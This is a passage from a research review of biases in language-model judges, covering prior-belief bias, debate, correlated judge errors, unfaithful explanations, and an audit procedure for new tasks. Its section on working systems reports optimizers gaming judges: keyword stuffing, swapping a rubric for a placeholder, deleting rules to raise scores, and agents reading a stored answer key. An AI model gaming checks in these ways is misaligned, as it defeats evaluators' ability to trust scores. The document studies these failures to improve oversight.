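Syllogisms may be different because they can be solved step by step, and each step provides evidence that doesn't depend on belief. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, chain of thought raised OLMo2 7B's accuracy on maths problems from 24% to 53%, but slightly lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on common-sense questions. Comparing an answer with a reference takes hardly any steps, so writing more may mainly give the judge a chance to recall the true answer. This explains when chain of thought helps, but not why the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did so well at the same grading task.

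*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* proposes an explanation called *sharpening*. Without chain of thought, a judge might split its probability between scores of 3 and 4, and the average preserves that uncertainty. After writing one chain of thought, it tends to commit to a single score. If sharpening had caused GPT-4o's failures with absurd references, voting over several chains should have helped, because different chains can reach different verdicts. On SciQ, voting hardly helped, so the cause was probably something else.

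The length of the reasoning could also matter, since Lee and colleagues allowed GPT-4o only five bullet points. But long reasoning is evidently not always necessary, because Qwen3 14B had a content effect of less than 2 points on syllogisms even with a prompt to keep its thinking concise.

That leaves the training itself, which may teach reasoning models to apply stated conditions and notice their own mistakes, because developers often reward them for answers that a program can check. This training doesn't seem to make them question their guesses in general. In the number puzzles, turning on reasoning helped Qwen3 models find more rules, but they proposed an even smaller share of tests that went against their current guess.

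The best test of these explanations would have one model grade incongruent items with reasoning on and with it off. Jayarao and colleagues made this comparison on ordinary items. Lee and colleagues used incongruent items but compared model versions with different training.

### Remedies compared

The table lists the main remedies, including some from earlier experiments. Effect sizes cannot be compared between rows because the measures differ.

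| Remedy | Task | Effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the reference | Grading against absurd false references (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o's accuracy gap on SciQ fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points | Most of the gap, and nearly all of it with plausible references |
| Instruction to ignore agreement | Rating persuasion (Zahraei and colleagues) | Little or none | The judges still favoured claims they agreed with |
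| Prompted chain of thought | Grading against false references (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o's gap on SciQ fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible references | The gap rose from 48.7 to 66.2 with absurd ones |
| Prompted chain of thought | Syllogisms (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 32B's content effect fell from 35 to 10 points | A smaller content effect |
| Trained reasoning | Grading against absurd false references (Lee and colleagues) | Qwen3 30B's accuracy on SciQ was 84.5%, against 49.3% for the ordinary version | It accepted a quarter of the true answers that contradicted the reference |
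| Trained reasoning | Ordinary pairwise choices (Jayarao and colleagues) | Accuracy rose by about 10 points | No test with objectives that conflict with beliefs |
| Training on many principles | Ranking answers by a stated principle (Yu and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 81.9% | The correct rankings came from model judges, which may share biases |
| Translation into logic | Syllogisms (Kartáč and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 84% to 96% | It works only where formal rules determine the verdict |
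| Fixed steering vector | Syllogisms (Valentino and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B's content effect fell from 44 to 6 | No benefit for two of eight models |
| Steering that depends on the argument | Syllogisms (Valentino and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 78% to 93% | It needs thousands of examples with known verdicts |
| Steering against self-preference | Choosing between summaries (Barzdukas and colleagues) | Three of four vectors corrected 97% of unjustified choices | The same vectors reversed 47% to 93% of justified choices of its own summary |
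| Instructions to seek counterevidence | Discovering number rules (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Reasoning models' success rose from 42% to 56% | Mixed results without reasoning, and no test on judges |
| Training in the same habit | Retrying maths problems (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B's success on a 2025 competition rose from 33% to 60% | No significant gain for the 32B model |

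## What this means for overseeing new and unusual tasks

A judge that does well on familiar tasks can still do badly on a new one, because the new task may contain far more incongruent items.

### How a good validation score can mislead

Suppose a judge is right on 98% of congruent items and 40% of incongruent ones (both figures are invented). If 5% of the test items are incongruent, its accuracy is

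$$0.95 \times 98 + 0.05 \times 40 \approx 95\%$$

If half the items in the new task are incongruent, the accuracy of the same judge is

$$0.5 \times 98 + 0.5 \times 40 = 69\%$$

With a fully counterintuitive objective, nearly every item could be incongruent, and the judge would do worse than a coin toss.

In a test of 200 items, this judge would make about ten mistakes, six of them on the ten incongruent items. Someone who read those mistakes might notice that most of them favour the same kind of answer, a warning sign that can't be seen in the average.

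### Picking the best of many outputs

People often generate many outputs and keep the one the judge scores highest, which can turn a modest bias into a large one. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs miss the objective but fit the judge's prior, and the other 90% meet the objective but go against the prior. All of these items are incongruent, so the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the bad outputs, or 6% of all outputs. Suppose it also gives its highest scores to accepted outputs that fit its prior. The chance that a bad output wins among *N* candidates is then at least

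$$1 - 0.94^N$$

The chance that the judge picks a bad output is 46% with 10 candidates and 95% with 50, compared with 10% for a random pick. With a weaker preference, this chance would rise more slowly, but a larger batch would still be more likely to contain an output that the judge prefers for the wrong reason.

Having a judge pick the best of several answers works well when its preferences suit the task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that this improved responses to medical and scientific questions. They also found that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. When GPT-OSS-20B scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its verdicts became less accurate, but the models trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores distinguished between answers that would otherwise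 have tied. Another language model graded the trained models, so preferences it shared with the judge may explain part of the gain.

### Failures in working systems

In September 2026, Wahi described eleven failures in systems that improve themselves. One language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Most of the tasks involved checking contracts and legal compliance, and many of the scores came from a judge. The failures fall into four groups: biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong labels, and *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

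Only a few of the eleven cases resemble belief bias. In the clearest one, a software library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. The judge had found the relevant code but counted the fault as a strength, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

Other cases show how an optimizer can exploit a judge's preferences. One judge favoured certain key terms in explanations of contract problems. The optimizer made the agent put those terms in every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, although the agent was no better at finding problems. In another case, the optimizer replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for each. Because 3 was close to the typical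 human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as an improvement.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality. After four rounds of changes to its rubric and instructions, its exact agreement with the reference scores was 43%, slightly below where it started. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised agreement to 52%. But with only 54 code repositories, that is an increase from 23 matches to 28, and a model had produced most of the reference scores. Zhang and colleagues found that their judges were usually most accurate when they gave the verdict first, so evaluators should test both orders for each judge.

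### Reviewing new research

Research reviewers often have to assess ideas unlike any they have seen. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how people do this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

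Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by having a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counting the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for other features of the proposals and their authors, the researchers estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. The reviewers may have misjudged unfamiliar ideas, but the study can't rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects.

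Language models seem to call too many ideas novel. In the benchmark from *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models rarely labeled an idea "not novel" and looked for some novelty even where there was none. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), model ratings cluster in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rate weak ideas harshly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave hypotheses written by a language model an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for those written by the papers' own authors. The experts' judgments did not support that preference.

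*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports a similar disagreement about research questions. Model judges preferred model-generated questions, while experts preferred questions from real papers. The judges' preference comes partly from the scoring, which compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from a paper. A preference for machine-written prose is unlikely to explain the result, because a model had also worded the questions from the papers. The experts found many of the generated questions too narrow, a fault the judges often missed unless the rubric mentioned it.

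Automated reviewers can be more or less likely than human reviewers to call work novel. In *PRISM* (2026), one system called the work novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers.

A judge's verdict can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the ideas it is judging. For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected papers whose reviewers agreed on whether the work was original, and added ideas written by an older model. In some cases, a judge changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when told that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel. When the set included generated ideas, removing a warning against trivial contributions from the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69 to 82 out of 100 but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78 to 70. Letting judges read related papers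 helped little. Some of the labels rest on the assumption that the generated ideas were less novel, but the changed verdicts show that the judges are unstable even if that assumption is wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

The comparison with people is loose because the grant reviewers scored impact, while the models scored novelty. A reviewer may recognise an idea as new and still doubt that it will work. None of these studies measured the models' beliefs about the ideas, so a general tendency to call ideas novel could explain much of the leniency. Leniency can do harm even when models don't favour particular ideas. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) argues that when reviewers barely distinguish good work from bad, they reward whoever can produce work that passes review with little effort.

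### Debates before a judge who already has a view

One proposal for overseeing systems with more knowledge than their judges is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on people with strong views about COVID-19. Before and after three rounds of argument, 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and the participants could question them.

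| Participants | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved each group's accuracy by about seven points. The gains reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy after the arguments. That lead is so large in the mainstream group mainly because consultancy lowered the group's accuracy. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, about half of the participants abandoned it.

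*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people in five experiments. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as early supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed, which made them more likely to accept related false claims. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

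People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy left it near 50%. Some of the gain after debate may not have come from people being persuaded of the correct answer, because the debate group started below chance and random guessing afterwards would have raised its accuracy to 50%.

The results for models were mixed. Carro and colleagues used the prompt to give each model judge either a true or a false general belief. These are the results for judges with the false belief:

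| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true, so debate moved it towards its assigned belief whether that belief was true or false. But the model may just have been following its prompt, so this is a poor test of beliefs acquired in training. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance.

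Debate therefore seems promising for human judges but unreliable for the weaker models. It may also work less well as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games in which debate did best of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Why more judges may not help

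Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far shared errors weaken a panel of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

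More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of a set of ordinary comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, although they came from different companies. Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more independent but didn't always make its majority vote more accurate.

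Judges with quite different designs also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared "errors" may reflect unusual human labels or unstated grading conventions. Still, passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

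These tests used ordinary items. If judges share a prior, they would probably make the same errors even more often on items that conflict with it, and a unanimous panel would then be no more trustworthy than one judge.

Letting judges discuss a case can also spread mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberate, judges in the minority often gave in. Those with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In seven-judge panels drawn from five models, however, deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

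### Why a judge's reasons may not reveal the cause

A judge's explanations may not reveal whether its prior affected the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler influence. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. GPT-4o showed a 30-point change on factual questions and never mentioned the dates either.

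Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates more often on factual questions, in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but the dates still affected their choices. On creative writing, the two models hardly ever mentioned the dates. All six judges in the study were older models, and the prompt asked only for a brief reason.

An explanation can also fit a verdict without having influenced it. Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Support was usually more common when the judge wrote the explanation after the verdict, too late to influence it.

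A judge's explanations are still worth reading, because GPT-4o sometimes wrote that it was overruling the reference answer. But a judge may rely on its prior beliefs without mentioning them.

### How far a judge should defer to an odd objective

One argument for strict adherence is that the person who wrote an objective can usually explain its purpose, while the judge can only guess. An objective that looks mistaken may come from a new law, a test of unusual behaviour or a deliberate exercise. Strict adherence also makes scores easier to interpret. If a judge departs from instructions that conflict with its beliefs, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a failed output or that conflict.

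People overseeing a model may want to reward it for admitting ignorance or for stopping when told to, even when the judge's training favours a complete and helpful answer. If the judge goes back to its usual standard without anyone noticing, the model being trained learns that standard instead.

The argument for letting judges use prior knowledge is that it can catch objectives that people wrote badly or that software corrupted. In an example from Wahi, a program converted reviewers' comments into labels. It marked a contract clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. An agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to raise the score. A judge that gave some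 weight to its own knowledge of contracts might have prevented this.

Harmful objectives are another reason for a safeguard. If a rubric rewarded the most effective instructions for fraud, a judge that applied it accurately would help the rubric's author select them.

These arguments concern different errors, so they conflict less than they seem to. Following the objective strictly does the most damage when the objective is wrong and nobody checks it, and overruling it does when the objective is right but surprising. Which error is more likely depends on the task. A factual answer key from an unreliable source deserves more suspicion than a criterion that an expert has written and tested. A judge's prior is also less likely to be reliable on an unfamiliar task, because nothing in its training covered the case.

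Neither argument justifies overruling an objective *silently*. Whoever wrote a faulty answer key would benefit from learning about the fault, and a judge that corrects for it without reporting it leaves it in place for the next judge.

### Applying the objective and reporting the conflict

As a middle course, the judge can give the verdict the objective requires and separately report that it disagrees. In Wahi's example, the judge would still have marked the agent wrong, but someone would have received a list of contracts whose labels looked mistaken, ideally before the optimizer acted on them.

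An evaluator can ask the judge for a verdict under the objective, then ask for its own opinion in a separate request that doesn't show the objective. A program can compare the two answers, so the judge doesn't have to notice any conflict itself. Separate requests also avoid inviting the judge to argue against the objective just before applying it, as GPT-4o did when it wrote out its reasoning about false reference answers.

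Suppose 2% of the labels on 1,000 pass-or-fail items are wrong, and the judge's own opinion is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the opinion will conflict with the label on 19 of the 20 wrong labels and on 49 of the 980 correct ones. A person could find nearly all the bad labels by checking those 68 items instead of all 1,000. This check would miss errors that the judge shares with whoever wrote the labels.

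This method works less well for a deliberately counterintuitive objective, because almost every item would produce a conflict. The judge should then report the conflict once, and the user can confirm that the objective is intended. Reporting also doesn't help if the verdicts go straight into training and nobody reads the reports. If the objective is seriously harmful, the judge should openly decline to grade rather than give a dishonestly low score, which would look like an ordinary verdict.

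None of the experiments described here tested this two-request method. It should make disagreement easier to find, but it can't ensure that the first verdict follows the objective.

### An audit before using a judge on a new task

Suppose a research funder wants a judge to pass proposals that contradict an accepted theory in a way an experiment could test. The judge may instead favour proposals that agree with the theory, and the funder could check for this.

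1. Ask the judge several times whether each of a large set of proposals is good, without stating the objective. Keep the proposals on which its answer is stable, since that answer shows its prior.
2. Have two people who understand the objective label the proposals independently. Use their labels and the judge's earlier answers to collect 100 proposals for each of the four combinations of objective and prior.
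3. Add 100 items with an equally unfamiliar objective that the prior neither favours nor opposes, such as following an invented code for naming samples. Poor results here would suggest that the judge has trouble with new rules in general.
4. Use half of each group to improve the prompt and keep the other half for the final test. Wahi's judge reached 80% agreement on the 15 code repositories used for tuning, but only 52% on the full set of 54.
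5. Run the final test several times. Include a reworded objective, which should leave the verdicts unchanged, and an exactly reversed one, which should change them. If the judge compares pairs, show each pair in both orders.
6. Swap irrelevant labels, such as dates or authors, and count how many verdicts change. Don't rely on the judge's explanations to reveal this.
7. Report accuracy separately for each group. With 50 final items in a group, 40 correct verdicts give an accuracy of 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Even a perfect result is compatible with an error rate of about 6%.
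8. Estimate how common each combination will be in real use, and weight the accuracies accordingly.
9. If the judge will select outputs, let it choose the best of 50 for a number of requests. Have people compare the winners with outputs picked at random, without knowing which are which. If the winners meet the objective less often, selection is doing harm.

If the judge's scores will train or improve an agent, the evaluator should also add a few *canary cases*, whose listed answers no honest analysis would produce. Wahi discovered their value by accident when agents that had found a stored answer key scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, including one whose listed answer was absurd. Without access to the key, agents scored 68%.

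The pattern of results suggests what to do next:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Good on congruent and neutral items, poor on both kinds of incongruent item | The judge follows its prior | Try another judge or a remedy, then repeat the test |
| Poor only where the objective requires acceptance | The judge wants outputs to satisfy both the objective and its prior, or is too strict | Compare with its acceptance rate on neutral items |
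| Poor on neutral items too | The judge doesn't understand the new rule or can't apply it | Clarify the rule and add worked examples |
| Verdicts change with order or irrelevant labels | The judge relies on features unrelated to the objective | Remove the labels, and accept only verdicts that hold in both orders |
| Good in every group, but selected outputs are poor | Rare errors receive very high scores | Choose from fewer candidates and have people check the winners |

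The results apply only to that judge, prompt and objective, so the funder should repeat at least the incongruent items whenever any of the three changes.
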